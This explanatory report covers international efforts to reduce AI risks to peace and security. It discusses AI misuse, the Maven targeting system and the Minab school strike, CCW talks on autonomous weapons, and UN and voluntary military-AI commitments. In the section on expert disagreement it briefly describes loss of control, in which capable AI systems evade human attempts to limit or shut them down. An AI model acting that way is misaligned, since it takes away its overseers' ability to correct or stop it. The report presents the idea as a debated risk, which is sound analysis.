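# International efforts to reduce AI risks to peace and security, and the role of AI developers

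## How can AI endanger international peace and security?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computing techniques that let machines solve problems that once required human thinking, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, writing a letter or steering a robot. AI affects war and peace in two ways. Armed forces adopt it for their own work, and soldiers, criminals or foreign governments find other uses for AI products that civilians built for ordinary purposes. *Promoting responsible innovation in AI for peace and security*, a set of teaching slides from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), calls these military adoption and civilian adoption.

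Military AI means AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics to choosing targets. Most of the diplomatic argument concerns autonomous weapon systems. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) gives the common description of these systems as weapons that, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Decision-support software only analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human commander, who can accept or refuse.

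The important term for civilian AI is "general-purpose model", an AI model that can do many different tasks. Large language models, such as Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, are the main example. They are also a clear case of dual-use AI, which is made for civilian purposes but can also serve military or harmful ends.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all these uses of AI once fighting starts. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain, and to take precautions, such as checking that a target is a military one. It does not cover dangers that arise in peacetime, such as the use of AI by criminal gangs or in election campaigns.

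*Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorts the dangers by how the harm comes about. In misuse, someone deliberately uses a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would object to. In an accident, the intended use has harmful effects that nobody wanted. Structural harm comes from the effects of AI's development and spread on economies, societies and relations between states.

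### Misuse

Small commercial drones increasingly have AI features that let them navigate on their own and follow a person or an object. These features are useful to farmers and photographers, but also to soldiers. DJI, the leading maker, said in 2022 that it had always opposed the use of its civilian drones in combat, but armies and armed groups have used them on a massive scale, above all in Ukraine.

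Anthropic reported in August 2025 that criminals had used Claude, through its coding tool, to plan and carry out parts of a campaign of data theft and extortion. They had it select which data to steal, set the ransom amounts and write the threatening notes. Although this was crime rather than war, it matters for security because, as Boulanin and colleagues point out, the same operation would otherwise have needed people and technical skill that the criminals may not have had, and a group with political aims could use AI in the same way.

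Boulanin and colleagues think AI differs in degree, and perhaps in kind, from other civilian goods that people have used for violence. They accept the comparison with goods such as the Toyota pick-up trucks that the terrorist organisation ISIS favoured ten years ago, which few would blame on the trucks. But AI lowers the skill an attacker needs and lets one attacker work at a much larger scale. It may also open new ways of doing harm. In one experiment, researchers showed that generative AI could design new toxic molecules. Real cases support the first two points, while the third rests on a laboratory demonstration, and designing a toxic molecule is far from making a weapon.

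### What a decision-support system does

The best-documented accident involves the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the US data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to have software sort through drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. By the time the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, it had become the main US platform for intelligence and targeting. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describe between them how a target moves through it:

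1. Maven gathers data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted communications and other sources onto one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target.
3. Human analysts check these labels.
4. Users build target lists by type (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders) and rank them by strategic importance. Claude has supported this step since late 2024.
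5. For a given target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
6. A person orders the strike. Maven then displays the results, and it can turn damage reports into a new target list within minutes.

People using Maven make decisions when they validate a label, when they pick a target and a weapon, and when they give the order. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders also review targets outside the software. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that humans always make the final decision to engage. By that account, Maven is not an autonomous weapon.

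AI targeting systems such as Maven increase the number of decisions people can make in a day. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that drew on more than 2,000. Armed forces understandably want this speed, and CSIS maintains that it need not reduce rigour or quality of judgment, but the first day of the war gives reason to doubt that.

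### Accident

On that day, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg how the school became a target.

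The building stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. One US analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The building was entered into Maven under its old classification, along with the other candidate targets, and was among the strikes recommended for the first day.

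Several checks could still have caught the error. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets, and staff used Maven to do much of the list preparation in minutes when it had once taken hours. Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, leaving Central Command with one specialist instead of ten, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. The New Indian Express' retelling, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, stresses that the people who did review it had high confidence in the classification. More reviewers relying on the same false premise would probably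 have approved the target too.

The Minab school strike could count as an AI accident in the SIPRI sense even if no software malfunctioned. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials blamed the people who had compiled the target list over many years, and said that software comparing old and new satellite images might well have caught the mistake. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021 that also killed civilians in error. These are good points against the idea that a machine chose to bomb a school, but a tool can work as designed and still cause harm through the way people come to rely on it. One form of this is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's suggestion because the machine made it.

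*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that operators now have "exceedingly small" windows to review a target. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, said that it often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up that error. The Minab strike closely fits his description. As of late November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so outsiders could not judge how much of the blame belonged to Maven and how much to the schedule or the staffing cuts. UN investigators, who reached no conclusion about the software, found in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to conclude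 that the strike was a war crime.

AI targeting systems can also misidentify objects. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites 2024 Pentagon figures in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures are old for this technology, and they have little bearing on the Minab strike, where the building was at the location given in the target list.

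### Structural change

Structural harm can occur without anyone committing a crime or making a mistake. The standard example is competition between armed forces. Testing a new system takes time, so a state that expects its rival to skip some tests has a reason to do the same. If both skip tests, both deploy systems they understand less well, and neither gains an advantage over the other.

In January 2026, the Pentagon openly argued for accepting some risk from military AI in order to move faster. It issued three memoranda on AI on 9 January, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth called military AI a race that speed wins, and told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", in a passage quoted in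 Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment here means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. He also named test and evaluation among the barriers that the department was "blowing up", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

These statements of intent show that the government considers delay the greater danger, but they do not establish that any particular system reached troops without enough testing. The government's rivals have reason to reach the same conclusion, since the armed forces of China and Russia, like those of Ukraine and the United Kingdom, have also introduced AI into their targeting, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*.

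Civilian AI also adds to the competition. If developers publish their most capable models for anyone to download, weaker armed forces and malicious groups benefit too. If developers or governments restrict access, the states left out may look for other ways to exert pressure. Boulanin and colleagues find that both are already happening: people have misused open models, and China responded to US limits on its access to AI chips with measures that included a UN General Assembly resolution critical of export controls. The structural dangers they list also include unemployment that leads to unrest, conflict over the minerals and water that AI uses, and populations so dependent on AI advice that a hostile state could use it to steer them.

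### Where experts disagree

Hardly anyone disputes that people will misuse AI, but there is disagreement about how bad the results will be. SIPRI and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs asked a small group of experts from government, universities, civil society and industry about this in dialogues held between 2022 and 2025. Participants rated their concern about three kinds of misuse from 0 to 5. They also said whether generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, was "game-changing" in each domain, meaning that it introduced new threats rather than only extending or altering old ones. The averages below are calculated from the published counts.

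| Misuse of AI for | Gave the top rating of 5 | Average rating | Called generative AI game-changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ends (surveillance, deception, persuasion) | 14 of 15 | 4.9 | 8 of 15 |
| Cyberattacks | 9 of 15 | 4.4 | 9 of 14 |
| Physical attacks | 1 of 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 11 |

Each poll question received only 11 to 15 answers, all from people the organisers had invited, so the results cannot be used to estimate what experts in general believe. The gap between the answers on political and physical misuse is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference in how the respondents saw the two. The answers on cyber misuse are probably the most outdated, because they predate the models of 2026, which are far better at breaking into computer networks.

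The discussion afterwards may be more informative than the scores. Participants tended to judge a risk by what they knew best. On biological weapons, AI researchers worry that models reduce the knowledge needed to design and use them. Biosecurity specialists answer that information was never the only obstacle, and that states with past weapons programmes found such weapons neither easy nor cheap to produce. The two groups disagree about whether a lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back, and measuring what a chatbot can explain will not resolve that disagreement.

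Experts disagree more about accidental and structural dangers, because they dispute how likely these are as well as how severe. They disagree most about loss of control, in which highly capable AI systems evade human attempts to limit them or shut them down. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, considers it increasingly plausible. Others find it implausible and a distraction from present harms, such as the inequality and ecological damage that researchers focused on the Global South often put first. The sceptical case in Boulanin and colleagues rested partly on a forecast that progress would soon slow for lack of data, computing power or better methods, but it has not slowed in the year since. Another sceptical argument, that society will take decades to absorb even very capable AI, does not depend on that forecast.

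### Why companies matter, and why diplomacy has two tracks

Armed forces buy much of their AI from civilian companies or adapt what those companies sell. The Pentagon's January strategy, quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, describes the department's transformation as a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". Google was an early partner in Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over, and NATO acquired a version of the product in 2025, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a frontier developer, meaning that it builds the most capable general-purpose models. When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over limits on Claude's use, a senior official conceded that the department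 had depended on a single AI vendor and could not easily switch to another. Such dependence gives a company influence over how a state fights, even if the company does not want it.

States have mostly discussed military and civilian AI separately. They discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. They discuss military AI more broadly in the UN General Assembly and at the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. Civilian AI is discussed at summits on advanced models and in two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The mandates of both bodies cover only non-military AI. Bruun and colleagues describe "a clear separation" between military and civilian discussions inside the UN.

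The split between civilian and military discussions follows from each forum's mandate, and it leaves a gap over how people might turn civilian AI into weapons. States negotiating the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the two new bodies, largely left this out because military uses were beyond its scope, while the CCW and REAIM meetings have kept to systems that armed forces develop. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven did come up in June 2026, when UN members met in Geneva for their first exchange on military AI, but the United States did not attend. The European Union has begun to combine civilian and military AI policy by listing defence among the 11 priority sectors in its October 2025 strategy for spreading AI through the economy.

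## What have states agreed about autonomous weapons?

States have agreed on a working description of autonomous weapon systems, on the principle that humans must exercise control and judgment over them, and on spending 2027 and 2028 developing an international instrument. They have not agreed that it will be legally binding. Almost all of this work has taken place in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where governments have discussed the subject for more than a decade.

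The main worry about autonomous weapons is that the person who activates one probably does not know whom or what it will strike, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, raises this concern in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Activists say drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflict zones but are not yet widespread, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV.

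### A treaty that runs on consensus

The CCW dates from 1980 and limits particular weapons through separate protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A binding rule on autonomous weapons would most naturally be a new protocol. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They hold a review conference every five years, and since 2017 a group of governmental experts has done the detailed work on autonomous weapons. The group consists of government delegations rather than independent specialists, and the ICRC and campaign groups attend as observers.

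Because the parties decide by consensus, each of them in practice has a veto. The veto extends to procedure, so a government can hold up a meeting by disputing who may attend. CCW meetings can also end early, as in 2025, when the parties' annual meeting was planned for three days but lasted 31 minutes, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. Defenders of the convention reply that it brings the major military powers into talks with other states.

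In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or a political declaration. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, led the talks using a "rolling text" that he kept revising. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its final report on the night of 4 September 2026. He presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. The transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records what governments thought of the report.

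### Which weapons count

*Rolling text* (2025) is the 18 December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It provisionally follows the usual description of such a weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Delegates had argued at length over the words "lethal" and "identify".

China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which is in the group's mandate. Most other states wanted to drop it. They argued that lethality depends on how people use a weapon, and that the word could open a loophole for systems that only injure people or wreck vehicles. The ICRC won wide support for its suggestion to keep the word but add that a system still counts even if someone can use it without killing anyone.

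India, Japan and Singapore wanted "identify" in the text, so that only a weapon performing all three tasks would count. They warned that without it, the rules might cover ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were among those who thought that selecting a target already involves identifying it, and that the extra word might exclude some weapons. Bruun and colleagues, who trace both disputes, conclude that governments were really disagreeing about how many kinds of weapon a future instrument should cover.

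According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch put on record how the group understood the final wording on the last day of the September session. He said a system counts as an autonomous weapon if it can find and attack targets by itself, whatever its designers built it for. A company therefore could not exclude such a drone by calling it a reconnaissance product. He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". If soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, the exception applies because they have chosen the group themselves. But if they give the weapon a category, such as tanks, and leave it to choose among those it meets, it counts as autonomous.

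### Two tiers, and the human in them

Most states want to regulate autonomous weapons in two tiers. The first would prohibit systems that nobody can use in compliance with international humanitarian law, and the second would allow all others under limits. In the December draft, the first tier included weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and any use of a system whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

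These prohibitions add little to existing law, which already bans indiscriminate weapons, whether or not they are autonomous. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) went further, proposing to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature". These are objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks, rather than lorries or buildings that become targets because of how an army uses them. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, also wants to ban systems that target people, as well as any that humans cannot meaningfully control.

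Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that autonomy could make attacks less harmful. The last point has some support even among states that want rules, since the General Assembly has recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances. But it only supports permitting some systems, which the second tier would do anyway.

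With the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", in den Bosch tried to combine two positions. Some states had asked for "meaningful human control", which implies that a person makes decisions continuously. Others held that the human involvement the law requires depends on the situation. A weapon searching for warships far out at sea, for example, might need less supervision than one searching for vehicles in a town. By 2025 most states accepted the phrase, but they disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that humanitarian law already implies such control. The United States called it useful guidance but denied that the law requires it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States also objected that states understand such terms differently. India and Israel questioned whether the duty would apply during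 design as well as use.

The disagreement matters because, if Austria is right, a state that gives up this control is already violating the law, even without a new treaty. The September report affirms that complying with the law requires control and human judgment, and the United States praised those paragraphs. Türkiye joined the consensus only after recording its view that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. It is therefore doubtful that states interpret the agreed wording the same way.

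### What the rules would ask of a designer

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose one has a camera and an image-recognition model, and soldiers can set it to attack the first armoured vehicle it finds. It meets the description above because the munition selects the specific vehicle after the soldiers specify the category. The December draft is the most detailed public guide to what the designers of such a weapon would have to do.

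The first question is whether the munition belongs in the prohibited tier. If its model cannot tell an armoured vehicle from a school bus, the munition may be inherently indiscriminate. If nobody can predict how it will react to objects missing from its training data, its users cannot anticipate its effects. This second test depends on the circumstances of use, so the same munition might fail it over a town but pass it over an empty desert.

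If the munition passes, the second tier applies. For this weapon, the draft's measures would come to roughly the following:

- The software accepts only military objects as targets, with no setting for civilian vehicles.
- The user sets a perimeter and a time limit, and the munition stops searching when it reaches either. It therefore has to know where it is even when an enemy jams satellite navigation.
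- The user also sets a maximum number of attacks. A single munition can attack only once, so this matters mainly when an army launches fifty together.
- The munition cannot significantly change its own mission in flight, for example by learning from what it sees, unless a person intervenes.
- An operator can switch it off in time, or it disarms or destroys itself. Since an enemy can jam the radio link, a careful designer would probably provide both.
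- The developer and the army test it, including in realistic simulations of the places where soldiers will use it, and look for bias in the training data. Operators get a display they can understand and training in what the munition cannot do.
- Lawyers review the weapon before the army adopts it, and again after any change that significantly affects how it selects targets. A new version of the recognition model could easily be such a change.

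The draft addressed all these requirements to states, mostly with the word "should". They would apply to companies only through contracts and national law. But the draft linked them to engineering, because states were to take them into account in "design, development, and use".

The reference to design and development was dropped during the September session. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version also does not mention ethics or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. At the preparatory meeting, Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a human authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets. Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews after modification, and Brazil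 and the ICRC regretted the loss of the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects.

The deleted provisions were the ones that dealt most directly with changing software, so their loss is serious for the loitering munition. A model that engineers retrain every few weeks is hard to govern with one legal review at the start. The remaining provisions cover the need for human control, legal review of new weapons, measures against bias, and the rule that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. The United States told the same meeting that the group had simply needed more time to agree on when states should review modified systems.

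In den Bosch removed a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring systems that nobody could use lawfully. In the 3 September session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations objected to "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the text as a basis for later work.

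### The Seventh Review Conference

By September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. A year earlier, 42 parties had signed a joint statement supporting the move. The ICRC's delegate told the preparatory meeting that the experts' mandate was over and that the only sensible next step was to write the instrument. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that the conference launch negotiations.

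The opponents had different reasons. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, and each state to decide its own forms of human control. The United States asked for several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with more sessions and specialised subgroups. Both governments prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising a technology that has peaceful uses. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

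Singapore probably made the best argument for waiting. It shares the hope for binding rules, but doubted that a premature treaty would work if the states most able to build these weapons stayed out. Austria had told the same meeting that another mandate to deliberate would settle none of the open points. More talks also seem unlikely to bring in the reluctant states. Russia and the United States hardly changed their positions on binding rules during three years of detailed drafting, although both accepted a common description of the weapons.

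The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. According to Notizie.it (2026), Russia blocked formal sessions for much of the week because it objected to observers, including the European Union, taking part, so delegations had to work informally. Two EU diplomats said that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding regulation. "Some people are hiding behind Russia", a Brazilian diplomat said. France suggested a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany proposed the looser term "international instrument". In the final hours, Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands. The Brazilian diplomat said they feared leaving with nothing.

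The parties gave the experts a new mandate in 2027 and 2028 for the "elaboration" of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group will report to a meeting of the parties in 2028 and recommend what legal form the instrument should take. It could be a binding protocol, but the mandate does not commit the parties to one.

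Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called this a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu conceded that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026, but said that the path to one was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The coalition counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference, according to a second report by Anews. It also complained that many of the discussions had excluded observers. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International told the Associated Press that states were putting the problem off for two more years.

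The new mandate gives optimists some support because it covers the instrument itself, while the previous one covered only elements of an instrument. Delegations that draft such a text line by line will be negotiating, even if the mandate doesn't use that word. But the parties have postponed the choice they disagree about most, and any one of them can block it again in 2028. Türkiye has already said on record that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. Unless several governments change their position, a non-binding document or something like the French hybrid looks more likely than a protocol.

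### Going around the veto

The majority is much larger in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 1 December 2025, the Assembly adopted its third resolution on autonomous weapons, 80/57, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Belarus, Burundi, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained.

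Support for a treaty is weaker than the vote count implies. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) only called on CCW parties to work towards completing the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea neither opposed it nor abstained, yet a year later diplomats counted all three among the states resisting binding rules. An earlier resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticised resolution 80/57 for not ordering further consultations and for failing to reflect most states' wish to start negotiating.

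In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a stronger successor resolution with the support of 163 states. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, and urged states after the review conference to find a way to act on it.

One way would be to negotiate in the General Assembly, which Stop Killer Robots proposed before the conference as an alternative if consensus failed. Every UN member takes part there, including those outside the CCW, and a majority can decide. Delegates could also discuss police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to armed groups, which CCW talks on the law of armed conflict largely leave aside. Panama has suggested another option, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call for a conference on a new protocol and invite all states. The 70 parties that favour negotiations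 would be enough to do this, but some that support talks in the existing group might not go as far as asking for a separate conference.

Like-minded states could also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. This route would probably be the quickest and produce the strictest text, because only governments that wanted a ban would write it. Russia, South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against moving or splitting the discussion, though only South Africa among them wants a negotiating mandate.

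Both sides can cite these two treaties as precedents. The landmine treaty still has very wide support. In December 2025, 159 states voted for a resolution promoting it, and only Russia voted against. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and by the time of that vote several countries were preparing to leave the landmine treaty. Autonomous weapons would also be harder to police. Inspectors can identify a mine by examining it, but the same drone may attack with or without human approval depending on its software, and outsiders often cannot tell which happened. A treaty without the United States and China would also leave out the countries where most frontier AI developers are based.

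A treaty made outside the CCW could still bind the armies of the states that joined it and put pressure on the rest. But most states prefer to keep the talks in the CCW for now, and the new mandate gives them a reason to wait until 2028 before trying anything else.

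## What have states agreed about other military uses of AI?

States have agreed that existing international law applies to every military use of AI, and that they should keep discussing the subject. All their other commitments are voluntary. Groups of states have endorsed principles for responsible use, always without Russia and most recently without the United States or China. Some nuclear-armed states have promised that a human will make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

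Other military uses of AI include targeting support such as Maven, intelligence analysis, planning, logistics, cyber defence and early-warning systems for nuclear attack. A person normally makes the final decision in all of them, so the principle of human control, which dominates the talks on autonomous weapons, addresses fewer of the risks here. People approved the strike on the school in Minab, for example. The risks depend more on how much time people have to decide, how good their information is, and whether they can tell when the software or the data behind it is wrong.

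### From a resolution to a dialogue

In 2024, South Korea and the Netherlands, which had started the REAIM summits the year before, proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI. In the First Committee, 165 states voted for the draft, two (North Korea and Russia) voted against it, and six abstained, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 as resolution 79/239.

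The UN General Assembly's resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024) covers military AI systems from the pre-design stage to decommissioning. In it, states affirmed that the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law apply at every stage. Almost everything else in the resolution encourages states to assess the risks, hold exchanges and share good practice with developing countries. The need for safeguards on human judgment and control over the use of force appears only in the preamble, which contains no commitments.

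The most practical part was a request to the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Thirty-one states and the European Union replied in time for his first report on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (United Nations, A/80/78, 2025). Respondents included China, Russia, Israel, India and the United Kingdom, but not the United States.

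Speed came first among both the advantages and the worries that governments described. AI can sort intelligence quickly and give commanders a fuller picture of the civilians near a target. It can also shorten the time for decisions, which makes misunderstanding and unintended escalation more likely. Both claims can be true, because an army that saves an hour drawing up a target list can spend it checking the targets or striking more of them. The report summarises the states' views without weighing them, so it doesn't show which use of the time is more common.

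Governments also mentioned uses that get less attention, such as disposing of unexploded bombs, monitoring ceasefires, verifying arms-control agreements and investigating civilian deaths. The technical dangers they listed included data poisoning (an enemy corrupting the data a model learns from), operators trusting software too much, and armed forces relying too heavily on outside suppliers.

They disagreed about nearly every next step. Some wanted a binding framework, while others saw no need for new law at present. Several opposed even the phrase "norms, rules and principles" because they said it lacked consensus. Some thought "meaningful human control" was too vague, and one view was that it could hamper legitimate research. In his own conclusions, Secretary-General António Guterres described maintaining human responsibility as the main challenge and asked the Assembly to take concrete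 steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

In resolution 80/58, the Assembly chose a smaller step: three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, after which UNODA would write a factual summary for the First Committee. According to the United Nations, 167 states voted for the resolution on 1 December 2025. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, while Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Argentina had already told the Secretary-General that states should avoid "general or premature regulations" that hold back legitimate defensive technology.

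The United States supported the 2024 resolution but opposed resolution 80/58. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States said the new text risked starting down a path towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution does not create such a regime or give anyone power over a state's systems. The objection makes more sense as a worry about where talks might lead, and some participating states do want the talks to produce binding rules.

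The exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Experts explained how armed forces already use AI, and participants then considered responses that, by Klare's account, ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, to exchanges of information. Russia's representative adamantly opposed any binding measure. Participants largely agreed only that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador asked governments to spend the following months considering what the Assembly might do next.

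On 30 October 2026, the First Committee approved a third resolution with 171 votes in favour. According to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), it provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The committee's texts go to the full Assembly in December, where the result seldom changes much. In two years, the UN has moved from collecting written views to holding a single informal meeting and then to planning a dialogue. This is some progress, but the dialogue is not a negotiation, and neither the 2024 nor the 2025 resolution asked any government to change how it uses AI.

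### The voluntary track

Outside the UN, states have been more specific. The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

Governments that endorse the declaration agree that lawyers should review new systems and that senior officials should oversee the uses with the gravest consequences. Engineers should document their methods and data well enough for defence staff to audit them. Each system should have a defined purpose, and the armed forces should test it throughout its life. Operators should learn its limits and how to resist automation bias. Someone must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

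These are sensible measures, and training against automation bias or closer senior oversight might have helped at Minab. The United States led the declaration, but its forces struck the school. The declaration has no inspectors or penalties, and it doesn't stop a government from cutting the staff who would carry out the checks.

The REAIM summits include companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments. The first, at The Hague in February 2023, ended with a Call to Action that invited governments to draw up national strategies and principles. About 60 states supported it, including the United States and China. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action.

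Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026, after originally planning it for 2025. Only about 35 states endorsed its text, and neither the United States nor China did. The change of government in Washington probably explains part of the drop in endorsements, since the previous administration had backed both earlier texts. But it can't directly explain why about two dozen other states also dropped out. Some may have followed the American lead, and others may have been less willing to sign as the principles became more concrete. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

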